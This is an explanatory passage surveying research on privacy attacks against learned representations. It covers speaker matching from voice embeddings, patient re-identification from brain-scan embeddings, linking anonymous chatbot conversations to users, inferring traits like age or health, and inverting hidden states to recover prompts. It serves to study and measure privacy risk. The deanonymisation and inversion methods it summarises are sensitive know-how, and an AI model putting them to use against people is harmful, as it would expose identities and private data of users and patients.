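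The alternative is the true accept rate (TAR) at a given false accept rate (FAR). The researcher decides what share of different-person pairs can be wrongly accepted, finds the threshold that gives that share, and reports the share of same-person pairs accepted at that threshold. In the example, TAR is 60% at a FAR of 10%.

Ten different-person pairs are too few to establish the even better result in the last row of the table, where the attacker finds 40% of true matches and no false ones. The smallest nonzero FAR measurable with ten pairs is 1 in 10. Even with 20,000 such pairs, a FAR of 1 in 10,000 would be based on only two accepted pairs.

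### What a weak match is worth

Suppose an attack has a TAR of 5% at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. It misses 95% of the people it looks for, which a developer might regard as safe. But a match is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 times likelier for the right person than for a wrong one. This ratio multiplies whatever odds the attacker started with:

odds after a match = odds before × TAR / FAR

If one of 100 suspects is certainly the speaker, the odds on any one suspect are 1 to 99 before the test. After a match they rise to 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%. Over 1,000 such cases, the attack would pick out the right suspect 50 times and accept a wrong one about 10 times. It would accept nobody in about 940 cases, which matters little to an attacker with many recordings.

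If the *gallery* (the set of enrolled people) has one million people, the odds that a match is correct are only about 1 to 2,000, because each search accepts about 100 wrong people and accepts the right one just 5% of the time. A match multiplies the odds by 500, which provides about 9 bits of information, while singling out one person in a million takes about 20. A match alone therefore can't identify the speaker, but the attacker may have other clues. If the speaker must be one of 100 employees of a certain firm, the odds that a match among them is correct are again about 5 to 1.

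Both calculations assume that the right person is in the gallery. If there is a 10% chance that the speaker is among the 100 suspects, 1,000 cases produce 5 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones, so about a third of the matches are correct. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty of such an attack depends on the number of candidates and the prior chance that one of them is a match.

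Lermen and colleagues also improved a weak search by having a language model reason about its results. They tried to link users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had revealed, a search over embeddings of the summaries produced a shortlist, and a language model then reasoned about the candidates. With the threshold set so that 99% of the attack's guesses were correct, embedding search alone found 4.4% of the users, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%.

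These users had listed their LinkedIn profiles in their forum biographies, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous, even though the researchers removed the links. Every user in this test also had a match among the candidates. Still, the 4.4% result suggests that judging an embedding only by what it reveals on its own can be misleading.

### An encoder trained to hide the speaker

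*Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a closed-set score and a verification score can differ. It studied a speech recogniser whose encoder runs on the user's device and whose decoder turns the representation into text in the cloud. The researchers wanted the representation to keep the words but remove the speaker's identity.

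They first trained a recogniser on about 961 hours of read English from a public collection called LibriSpeech. Then they attached a classifier to the encoder's output, which had to name which of 251 speakers was talking. The classifier and the recogniser trained together in opposition, a method called *adversarial training*. The classifier tried to reduce its own loss, L_spk, while the encoder tried to reduce

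L_ASR − α L_spk

where L_ASR is the loss on speech recognition. The encoder therefore gained by transcribing well and by making the classifier fail. The number α sets how much hiding the speaker matters. At α = 0 the system is an ordinary recogniser, and Srivastava and colleagues also tried 0.5 and 2.

They attacked each version in two ways. For closed-set identification, they froze the encoder, let the classifier adapt to it for five more passes over the data, and tested the classifier on two held-out recordings from each of the 251 speakers.

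For verification, they trained a new attacker on each version's representations. The attacker combined an *x-vector* network, the state of the art in speaker recognition at the time, which condenses a recording into one vector, with a statistical model that scores pairs of vectors. The network's training set had 373,985 recordings, including copies with added noise, echo, music or other voices. The 29 test speakers appeared in none of the training data. The attacker enrolled each with one minute of speech and scored 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs.

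| What the attacker sees | Words wrong in the transcript | Naming one of 251 speakers (chance 0.4%) | EER on 29 new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features before the encoder | – | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder output, α = 0 | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder output, α = 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder output, α = 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Adversarial training was very successful by the closed-set score, though it raised the word error rate by 1.6 points. It also lowered the EER by 3.5 points, making unseen speakers slightly easier to match. With only 29 test speakers, some of that fall may be chance, although the EER fell for both men and women and at both settings of α. The safer conclusion is that adversarial training gave no protection against matching. Ordinary speech-recognition training had given much more, raising the EER from 5.72% to 23.07%, though that is still far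 from the 50% of an attack that does no better than chance.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest several explanations without testing them. They trained their classifier to identify speakers, not to compare recordings, so nothing in the training penalised the encoder for leaving two recordings of a speaker outside the training set alike. The classifier may also have been too limited, 251 speakers may have been too few, or the values of α may have been badly chosen. They planned to replace the classifier with an adversary that does verification.

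The two attacks differed in training as well as in task. The classifier was trained on 97 hours of speech and the x-vector network on 1,389. The classifier was also the adversary the encoder had been trained to defeat, given a little extra training, while the verifier was trained from scratch. A new and larger closed-set classifier might well have scored far above 2.5%.

Researchers had been treating a failed classifier as evidence that a representation no longer encoded the speaker. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018) bases its test on the premise that if nobody can train a classifier to predict the speaker from a representation, the representation does not encode the speaker, or does not do so effectively. Srivastava and colleagues' result undercuts that premise, at least for classifiers of known speakers.

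Later work supports the broader point that speakers can still be matched from the internal representations of models built to process words. Kuzmin and colleagues trained a verifier on the layers of SALM-Duplex, a voice-dialogue model. The verifier's EER rose from 7.5% at the first layer to 20.1% at the last in one version of the model, and from 24.6% to 32.1% in a version with a different speech encoder. Speakers were harder to match from later layers, but no layer's EER came close to 50%, which is chance level.

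Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, gives the attacker more information about the speaker. *Whisper-SV* (2024) reports training a separate verifier on each layer and finding the most useful layers around the 20th, past the middle of the encoder. *Whisper-PMFA* (2024) combined layers 17 to 24 and reached an EER of 1.42% on VoxCeleb1, a standard test of speaker recognition. That was 29% lower than the error of ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-recognition model from Chhaglani's audit. The 1.42% isn't directly comparable to the 23.07% from 2019, because it is for the whole verifier, including the parts that learned from speaker labels, and the recordings differ. Neither study tested adversarial training, so they don't show whether hiding some speakers makes others easier to match.

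### Matching patients by their brain scans

Hospitals may share embeddings of medical images instead of the images, for the same reasons that companies send voice vectors. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this hides the patient's identity. The attacker has brain scans from another source, runs them through the same public encoder that the hospital used, and looks for the closest match to each released embedding.

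The test covered five encoders, none of them trained on patient identities or on either of the two scan collections used in the test. The attack involved no training either. It compared embeddings using the Canberra distance, a fixed formula that adds up the differences between two vectors after scaling each difference by the size of the numbers compared. Each scan's embedding was treated in turn as the released one, and the embeddings of all other scans in the collection formed the gallery. The figures below give how often the closest scan belonged to the same patient.

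| Encoder | What it learned from | OASIS-2 (150 patients) | MIRIAD (69 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI, with anatomical measurements and age | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| DINO-ViT | Ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI | 66.5% | 97.1% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI | 57.6% | 97.3% |
| SAM-Med3D | Outlining organs in many kinds of scan | 13.9% | 77.5% |
| No encoder: 15 standard brain measurements | – | 75.0% | 99.9% |
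| Random guess | – | 0.7% | 1.5% |

DINO-ViT was trained without medical images, yet it came second on OASIS-2. The 15 measurements show that brain shape is distinctive, which explains why so many different encoders leak identity. An encoder that describes the shape well also captures information that identifies the person. SAM-Med3D leaked least, perhaps because of its training task, but Bajar and colleagues also gave it the least processed scans, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

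Every scan in this test had a match in the gallery. The attacker never had to decide that a patient was absent, so the test doesn't measure FAR. Searching a hospital with hundreds of thousands of patients would also produce many more wrong matches. MIRIAD is an easy test because it has few patients, with up to nine visits each, some only two weeks apart.

Similar visits also led to a dispute over an earlier result. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, used general-purpose medical encoders to re-identify patients from 40.3% of retinal photographs, 46.3% of OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) and 25.9% of chest X-rays. A network they trained for the purpose reached 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%. According to Vargas Quiros and colleagues, critics argued in a published reply that near-duplicate images in the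 test set could explain the general-purpose encoders' success, much as neighbouring video frames raised the scores in the eye-tracking test.

Bajar and colleagues guarded against this by removing 185 back-to-back repeat scans from MIRIAD, and the follow-up scans in OASIS-2 are spread over several years. Their results are therefore better evidence that the embedding encodes something lasting about the patient.

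### Matching authors by their text

People who don't want a chatbot company to know who they are can use a proxy, a service that passes on their prompts without their name or network address, but the company still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match anonymous conversations to those of its registered users.

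The experiment used two collections of real conversations: SWE-Chat, in which 146 developers talk to coding agents, and WildChat, with about 25,000 users of OpenAI's models. The latest quarter of each collection was treated as anonymous, and the attacker was given earlier conversations labelled with the users' identities. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers. In the simplest version, the attacker found the nearest known conversation and accepted its author if the match was close enough. Some of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations, so the attacker also had to recognise when there was no correct match.

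At a FAR of 10%, the attacker re-identified about 50% to 75% of the known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing re-identified less than 5% and 1%, respectively. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style or replacing names with placeholders made hardly any difference.

These rates are per user. Pham and colleagues count a known user as re-identified once the attacker links any one conversation correctly, and a stranger as falsely accepted once any one conversation passes the threshold, so somebody with dozens of conversations gives the attacker dozens of chances. If the anonymous users included equally many known users and strangers, the SWE-Chat attacker would correctly identify at least five people for each stranger wrongly accepted. On WildChat the ratio would be about one to one, before counting known users whom the attacker mistook for somebody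 else. The WildChat result is well above chance, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The SWE-Chat test has 146 users, too few to measure a FAR of 1 in 10,000, and 10% is about as strict as it allows.

A larger test of authorship, *AuthBench* (2026), shows how much gallery size matters. Huang, Zhang and Cardie collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and used 47 neural models to compare them by cosine similarity, with no training on authors. The best EER was 7.6%, from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. But when searching 21,808 documents for another by the same author, that model put one in its top five only 24.7% of the time, and the best model for this task did so 25.8% of the time. At the threshold that gives an EER of 7.6%, each search of this gallery would accept about 1,650 wrong documents.

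Even 7.6% probably overstates how well the models identify authors. Huang and colleagues scored every query against the whole pool, which mixes languages and genres, and a Korean review is easy to tell from a German news story without knowing anything about who wrote either.

Topic creates a similar difficulty, since text embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings of writing style, includes easy, medium and hard tests of whether the same person wrote two passages. The tests come from a series of competitions called PAN, and the hard ones keep to a single topic. The general-purpose model jina-embeddings-v3 scored 88.8 on the easy tests and 44.8 on the hard ones, while LUAR-CRUD, a model built for recognising authors, scored 86.6 and 61.2. The general model's drop suggests that it relied largely on subject matter.

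The developers in Pham and colleagues' study probably kept returning to the same projects, which would help explain why they were so much easier to match than WildChat users, even with file paths and repository names removed. A recurring project is as useful as writing style to a company that wants to link a customer's conversations, but much less useful for linking a person's work to what they write about their health.

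## Inferring attributes and combining them

An attacker who can't name the person behind a representation may still be able to infer their sex, age, accent or state of health. This is enough for some attackers. For example, a lender with leaked voice vectors might only want to know which callers sound ill. Several inferred traits together can also single out one person.

### Beating the base rate

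A probe that identifies individuals needs labelled samples of each target. Because people share traits, an attacker can train an attribute probe on volunteers or public recordings and use it on strangers without any enrolment data from them. A fair test therefore has to use people who were not in the training data, which Chhaglani's test for telling men from women did not do.

An attribute usually has few possible values, and one of them is often much more common than the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 callers have diabetes. A probe that answers "no diabetes" for everybody is right 90% of the time and reveals nothing. Compare it with a probe that makes more mistakes:

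| Probe | Accuracy | Flagged, of 100 with diabetes | Flagged, of 900 without | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the representation | 86% | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |

The last column is the *attribute inference advantage*, which Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, define for traits with two values:

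advantage = | Pr(flagged, given the trait) − Pr(flagged, without it) |

It is 0 for guessing and 1 for complete inference, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Their definition takes the best possible classifier, so any probe that a researcher actually trains gives only a lower limit. (They also prove that hiding an attribute has an inherent cost in usefulness.)

A simpler correction subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. This shows that the 90% accuracy is uninformative, but it also gives the second probe a score of minus 4 points, even though a caller it flags is four times as likely as the average caller to have diabetes.

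The problem also arises with real data. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, inferred traits of celebrities from recordings in VoxCeleb2, a public collection. Their classifier put 83% of speakers in the right one of three age groups, compared with 71% for a baseline that guesses at random in proportion to how common each group is. If the test set has the same proportions, the largest group contains about 83% of the cases, and always naming it would do as well as the classifier. The accent classifier was right less often, at 75%, but it chose among 29 accents and its baseline was 39%, so it revealed much more about the speakers.

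### Traits that the task does not need

A model can keep more information about its input than its task requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019) gave an early demonstration of this in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks for simple tasks and then trained probes on the last hidden layer to predict something else about the input.

| The network's task | The probe's target | Always naming the commonest answer | Probe |
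|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Sex, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records without age | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

The traits had little statistical connection with the tasks, so the networks weren't using them as shortcuts. Song and Shmatikov also trained the sex classifier on faces of a single race and then probed it with faces of four races. The probe was 61% to 62% accurate, nearly the same as when the training data had included all the races. They suggest that the early layers learn general-purpose features, and found that training on more varied faces moved the network further from its random starting point.

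When they trained the face network to defeat an identity probe, a new probe still named the right person 30.2% of the time.

Much larger models have since shown the same effect. Chiu and colleagues identified speakers almost perfectly from the representations of speech models trained on unlabelled audio. The models may not have learned all of this information, because some of it may survive from the input, just as a photograph shows race before any network processes it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes that probes can score highly even on encoders with random weights. An attacker benefits either way, but if the information merely survives, a developer may not be able to remove it by changing the task or the training labels.

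### A leakage score for anonymised voices

Voice anonymisers are meant to hide who is speaking while keeping the words, and their evaluations mostly measure whether an attacker can match speakers. In *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025) propose a score for the leakage of *soft biometrics*, traits such as sex and age that describe a person without being unique. The NIST researchers tested five systems built for a US intelligence research programme. As the attacker, they used a ready-made classifier, without further training, on anonymised speech from 223 Americans.

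The Soft Biometric Leakage Score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means *less* leakage. It has three components:

- *Attribute inference* (weight 0.4) takes the classifier's AUC for sex and for three age groups, and rescales the average so that chance gives 1 and perfect inference gives 0.
- *Linkage* (weight 0.4) is one minus the mutual information between true and predicted traits, as a share of its maximum.
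- *Subgroup protection* (weight 0.2) looks for groups, such as older women, whom the system protects worse than others.

| System | Attribute inference | Linkage | Subgroup protection | Score | AUC for sex | AUC for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHORTRESS | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.531 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| SHADOW | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.874 | 0.538 | 0.526 |
| kNN-VC | 0.877 | 0.993 | 0.604 | 0.869 | 0.543 | 0.580 |
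| RASP | 0.910 | 0.995 | 0.435 | 0.849 | 0.513 | 0.577 |
| VOXLET | 0.690 | 0.950 | 0.332 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.589 |

(The paper's prose gives lower totals for PHORTRESS and VOXLET, but the totals above fit the weights.)

The two AUC columns are more informative than the total. Mutual information stays small even when a leak is substantial. On an even split of men and women, a classifier that is right 66% of the time extracts only 0.075 bits, which would give a linkage component of 0.925. This component therefore raises every system's total. Seo and colleagues calculated it from the same untrained classifier's answers, so it can't show what a trained attacker would learn, although they infer from it that attackers are unlikely to learn a system's patterns. The subgroup component is also hard to interpret, because AUC measures how well a classifier ranks men against women and the paper doesn't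 explain how to compute it within a group that contains only older women.

VOXLET's result of 0.721 establishes a leak, but PHORTRESS's 0.501 shows only that one ready-made classifier failed on one collection of recordings. A semi-informed attacker, who trains on speech that PHORTRESS has already processed, might do better.

### What language models reveal about their users

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only counts of short sequences. It was 92% to 98% accurate, and all of the published scores fell within its margin of error. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the trait, so the probes can't settle whether the model forms a picture of its user.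 They still show a privacy leak, because someone who intercepts only the hidden states can learn the trait, however it got there.

Real users' traits are harder to infer. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations by some 2,700 paid participants who had reported their own traits, including age, gender, education and, in one of the two collections, region. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with no participant in both the training and test sets. They scored the probes with macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every group equally. The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the groups, and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 50. English proficiency was the easiest trait to predict.

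A different attack gives a language model somebody's text and asks it to guess the author's traits. The attacker needs the text but no access to hidden states. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models guess correctly around half the time. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested models on chat histories without any explicit statements about the user. Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of 0.51 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, compared with 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26 for always giving the most common answer. For the typical user, the first 5% of messages were enough to settle gender and country, but age took 70%.

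Prompting did much worse on Neplenbroek and colleagues' data. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the two they probed, did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Part of the difference is probably because Kimi was given one conversation at a time, often on a topic the researchers had suggested.

Hidden states may still be unsafe to share despite the weak probe results. An attacker could rebuild the prompt from them, as Fan and Wang did, and pass the recovered text to a stronger model.

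Models also change their recommendations in response to such cues. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found an internal signal in five models that tracks these changes, with correlations of up to 0.87. An eavesdropper who sees only the answers could probably infer little about the user from them, at least in ordinary conversations. Where Neplenbroek and colleagues found significant differences in recommended salary, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360, but individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

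### Counting down to one person

A trait that many people share can still help to identify one of them. EFF, a US digital-rights group, explains how to count its contribution in bits:

bits supplied = −log₂ (share of people for whom the fact is true)

Singling out one of *N* people takes log₂ *N* bits of information, or 19.9 bits for a city of one million. A birthday gives 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58.

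Suppose an attacker infers that a caller from that city is a nurse (one resident in 32, so 5 bits), has a Polish accent (one in 64, 6 bits) and is a woman (one in two, 1 bit). Subtracting these 12 bits leaves 7.9 bits, or about 244 candidates.

The calculation assumes that the traits are independent. If seven out of eight nurses are women, learning that a nurse is a woman supplies only −log₂ (7/8), or 0.19 bits, and leaves about 430 candidates. Learning that a nurse is a man supplies 3 bits and leaves about 60. Correlation lowers the total information on average, and at the extreme, a star sign adds nothing once the birthday is known. However, correlation also makes unusual combinations more identifying.

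The inferences may also be wrong. If men and women are equally common and the gender classifier is right with probability *a* for both, its answer supplies 1 − H(*a*) bits on average, where H(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *a*). This is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy and 0.28 at 80%. At 90% accuracy, a right answer adds 0.85 bits in favour of the true person, and a wrong one subtracts 2.32. An attacker who crosses off everyone who doesn't match the answer would then lose the target one time in ten, so it is better to lower the probability of those people and keep them on the list.

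Getting the remaining bits down to zero doesn't guarantee a unique match. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give the probability that nobody else in a population of *n* shares a profile that each person has with probability *p*:

uniqueness = (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With one million people and a profile worth 19.9 bits, *p* is one in a million and the uniqueness is 37%. A match would be correct about 63% of the time, because often one other person has the same profile.

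Rocher and colleagues estimate *p* with a statistical model that accounts for correlations between pairs of attributes. They applied it to a case in which the researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. They estimated a 77% probability that she had the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the probability would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. These figures are for recorded attributes, and a profile inferred by a classifier would identify people less reliably.

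It is also possible to measure identifying bits without naming any traits. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, compared a voice sample with a stored sample of every speaker in a collection, sorted the speakers by similarity, and noted where the true one ranked. If the true speaker is usually near the top, the feature discloses information even when it rarely puts the right person first. Over many samples, they calculated how far the ranks were from random:

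| Feature | Bits disclosed on average | Bits needed to single out a speaker | True speaker ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of wording | 0.66 | 13.5 | 0.58% |
| Pitch | 0.99 | 13.5 | 0.38% |
| Speech sounds | 2.45 | 13.5 | 10.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN speaker embedding | 9.97 | 10.3 | 96.7% |

If the first three features were independent, together they would supply 4.1 bits, which would reduce 11,696 speakers to the equivalent of about 680. But when Bäckström and colleagues modelled speakers individually, each feature could identify a few outliers almost perfectly, though each speaker's estimate was based on few samples.

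### Identifying speakers from inferred profiles

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an attacker could infer a speaker's traits from a recording and use them to find the speaker's name. Their classifiers, trained on 5,994 other speakers, inferred gender, age group, accent and profession from ECAPA-TDNN embeddings. The attacker had one recording of each of 72 targets and many named recordings of the same people. A target's profile had to match a named profile on all four traits, and the attacker chose at random if several people matched.

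In a second test, the target's recording first went through one of four voice anonymisers. The classifiers had not been trained on anonymised speech. The table gives the share of targets the attacker failed to identify.

| Target's recording | Named profiles inferred from speech | Named profiles taken from true traits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 72% |
| McAdams | 78% | 76% |
| STTTS | 82% | 62% |
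| NAC | 71% | 70% |
| ASRBN | 82% | 58% |

If every profile were the same, the attack would find one target in 72, an error of 98.6%. On original speech, it found about a third of the targets. It did better with inferred profiles than with true ones, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to correlated mistakes. A classifier that always mistakes a certain Canadian for an American will do so in both recordings, so the profiles still match. Classifier errors, especially consistent ones, therefore protect people less than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

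These error rates are not comparable with equal error rates, because exact matching has no threshold to adjust and its results depend on the number of candidates. An error rate of 67% is far better than chance here, but it would be worse than chance as an equal error rate.

Two figures in the last column also look too low. An inferred profile matches the true one exactly only if all four traits are right. For STTTS, the profession classifier was right only 26% of the time, so the attacker could identify at most 26% of the targets, but an error of 62% implies that it identified 38%. ASRBN has the same problem. This may be because the calculation left out targets who matched nobody. If so, the other figures may also make the attack look too strong.

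The attack would be much weaker in a larger population. Two genders, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions allow 1,044 different profiles, which provide at most 10 bits on average even if every inference is right. That is more than the 6.2 bits needed for 72 people but only half the number needed for a city of one million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a two-parameter model that uses a small experiment to forecast accuracy in a real population.

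An attacker could combine the inferred attributes with other evidence, such as a weak voice match worth 9 bits, but the information from the two would overlap. A voice match already reflects much of the speaker's sex and accent, so those traits would add little to it, while a profession inferred from what the person talks about could add nearly all of its bits.

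## Reconstructing the input from its representation

An attacker who can rebuild the original text, picture or recording from its representation gets everything in it, including any names. How well these inversion attacks work depends largely on how much access the attacker has to the encoder.

### Three kinds of attack

A *trained decoder* learns to turn representations back into inputs. The attacker runs many texts or pictures through the encoder and trains a model on the pairs of inputs and representations. This requires queries to the encoder, or leaked pairs, but not the encoder's weights. The output usually reads well, though the decoder may fill gaps with details that were common in its training data.

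A *search* looks for an input whose representation matches the target. If *f* is the encoder, *z* the target representation and *d* a measure of distance, the attacker wants

x̂ = arg minₓ d(f(x), z)

Searching for an input whose representation matches the target requires no training data, but it usually requires the model's weights to compute how to change the input so that its representation moves closer to the target.

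In *retrieval*, the attacker encodes a set of candidate items and picks those whose vectors are closest to the target vector. The attacker needs to be able to query the encoder or convert its vectors into those of another encoder. Retrieval finds the exact input only if it is in the set, but similar items may reveal enough.

Some attacks mix these methods. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two for text vectors. ALGEN trains a decoder on the attacker's own encoder, then fits a matrix that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's. Fitting the matrix takes only a few leaked vectors plus queries. Zero2Text needs no leaked data. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns how to score them by querying the victim's encoder. All the reconstruction attacks in the paper's comparison need either leaked pairs of texts and vectors or access to the encoder, which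 anyone can buy if the encoder is commercial.

### Why different prompts give different hidden states

A search can identify the right input with certainty only if no other input has the same representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (ICLR 2026) that this almost always holds for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots.

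A model of this kind splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, the token's *hidden state*. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last one depends on the whole prompt. (The "decoder" in "decoder-only" has nothing to do with the trained decoders above.)

Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt *s*, in a model with weights θ. Suppose the weights start as random draws from a continuous distribution and then go through any finite number *T* of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts *s* and *s′* within the model's length limit satisfy

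r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

The proof has four steps:

1. *Collisions are rare or universal.* Every component of the model is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. So the squared distance between the two hidden states is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had one weight θ and gave θ² for one prompt and θ³ for the other, the two would agree only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.
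2. *They are not universal.* It is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at the last token, the weights can make the last hidden state depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last hidden state.
3. *Random weights avoid collisions.* A random draw has zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. There are finitely many prompts within the length limit, so this holds for all pairs together.
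4. *Training doesn't create them.* A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none.

Someone who sets the weights by hand can still create collisions, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same vector. The proof also doesn't cover rounding. It gives no minimum distance between hidden states, so the states for two prompts could in principle be too close for a computer to tell apart.

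Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose hidden states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, mixed text and Python code through three sizes each of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. They found none in further models either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. This test took more than 343 billion comparisons for the smallest Gemma model. Rounding the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits didn't produce any collisions either.

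### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an attack called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token, tries candidates for the second, and continues to the end of the prompt. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

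On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, including ten made of random tokens, in 28 seconds on average. An earlier gradient-based method ran for over 100 minutes per prompt and recovered none of them. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It took about two minutes on average with Mistral and nine with Llama.

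Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower search than SIPIT on GPT-2 Small. For each token, their attack adjusts a vector until the model's hidden state matches the target, then tests the real tokens closest to that vector. With 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, the larger search recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds per token, while SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

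The slower attack lets an attacker detect errors without seeing the original input. After choosing each token, it runs the token through the model and measures the remaining mismatch. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for faulty reconstructions than for correct ones. Because the attacker can tell which reconstructions to trust, the attack is useful even if it seldom succeeds.

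The errors were also concentrated in words that don't identify anyone. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space. These were mostly common words such as "the" and "and", whose vectors lie close together in the model. Proper nouns, technical terms and digits were rarely wrong.

### Deep layers and secret weights

In split inference, a developer might hope to protect users by running more layers on the device, so that the server receives only representations from deep layers. Dong, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (USENIX Security, 2025) by attacking Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens.

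The search first finds vectors that reproduce the hidden states, then looks up the nearest token for each. This worked in layers near the input, but in deeper layers the gradients became too large for the search to converge. Describing each token's vector as a mixture of about 4,000 basis vectors kept the search stable in those layers.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
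| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 (last) | 4.0% | 56.0 |

(Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered, out of 100.)

If the injectivity theorem holds for Llama 2, the representation at every layer determines the prompt, so the decline reflects the difficulty of this particular search. SIPIT took only slightly longer on the last layer of GPT-2 Small than on the first, which suggests a better attack could remove much of the apparent protection.

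Dong and colleagues also reconstructed long prompts from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, including a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 86.9. They reconstructed none of the long prompts exactly in the main Llama 3 tests, but many errors were close substitutes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

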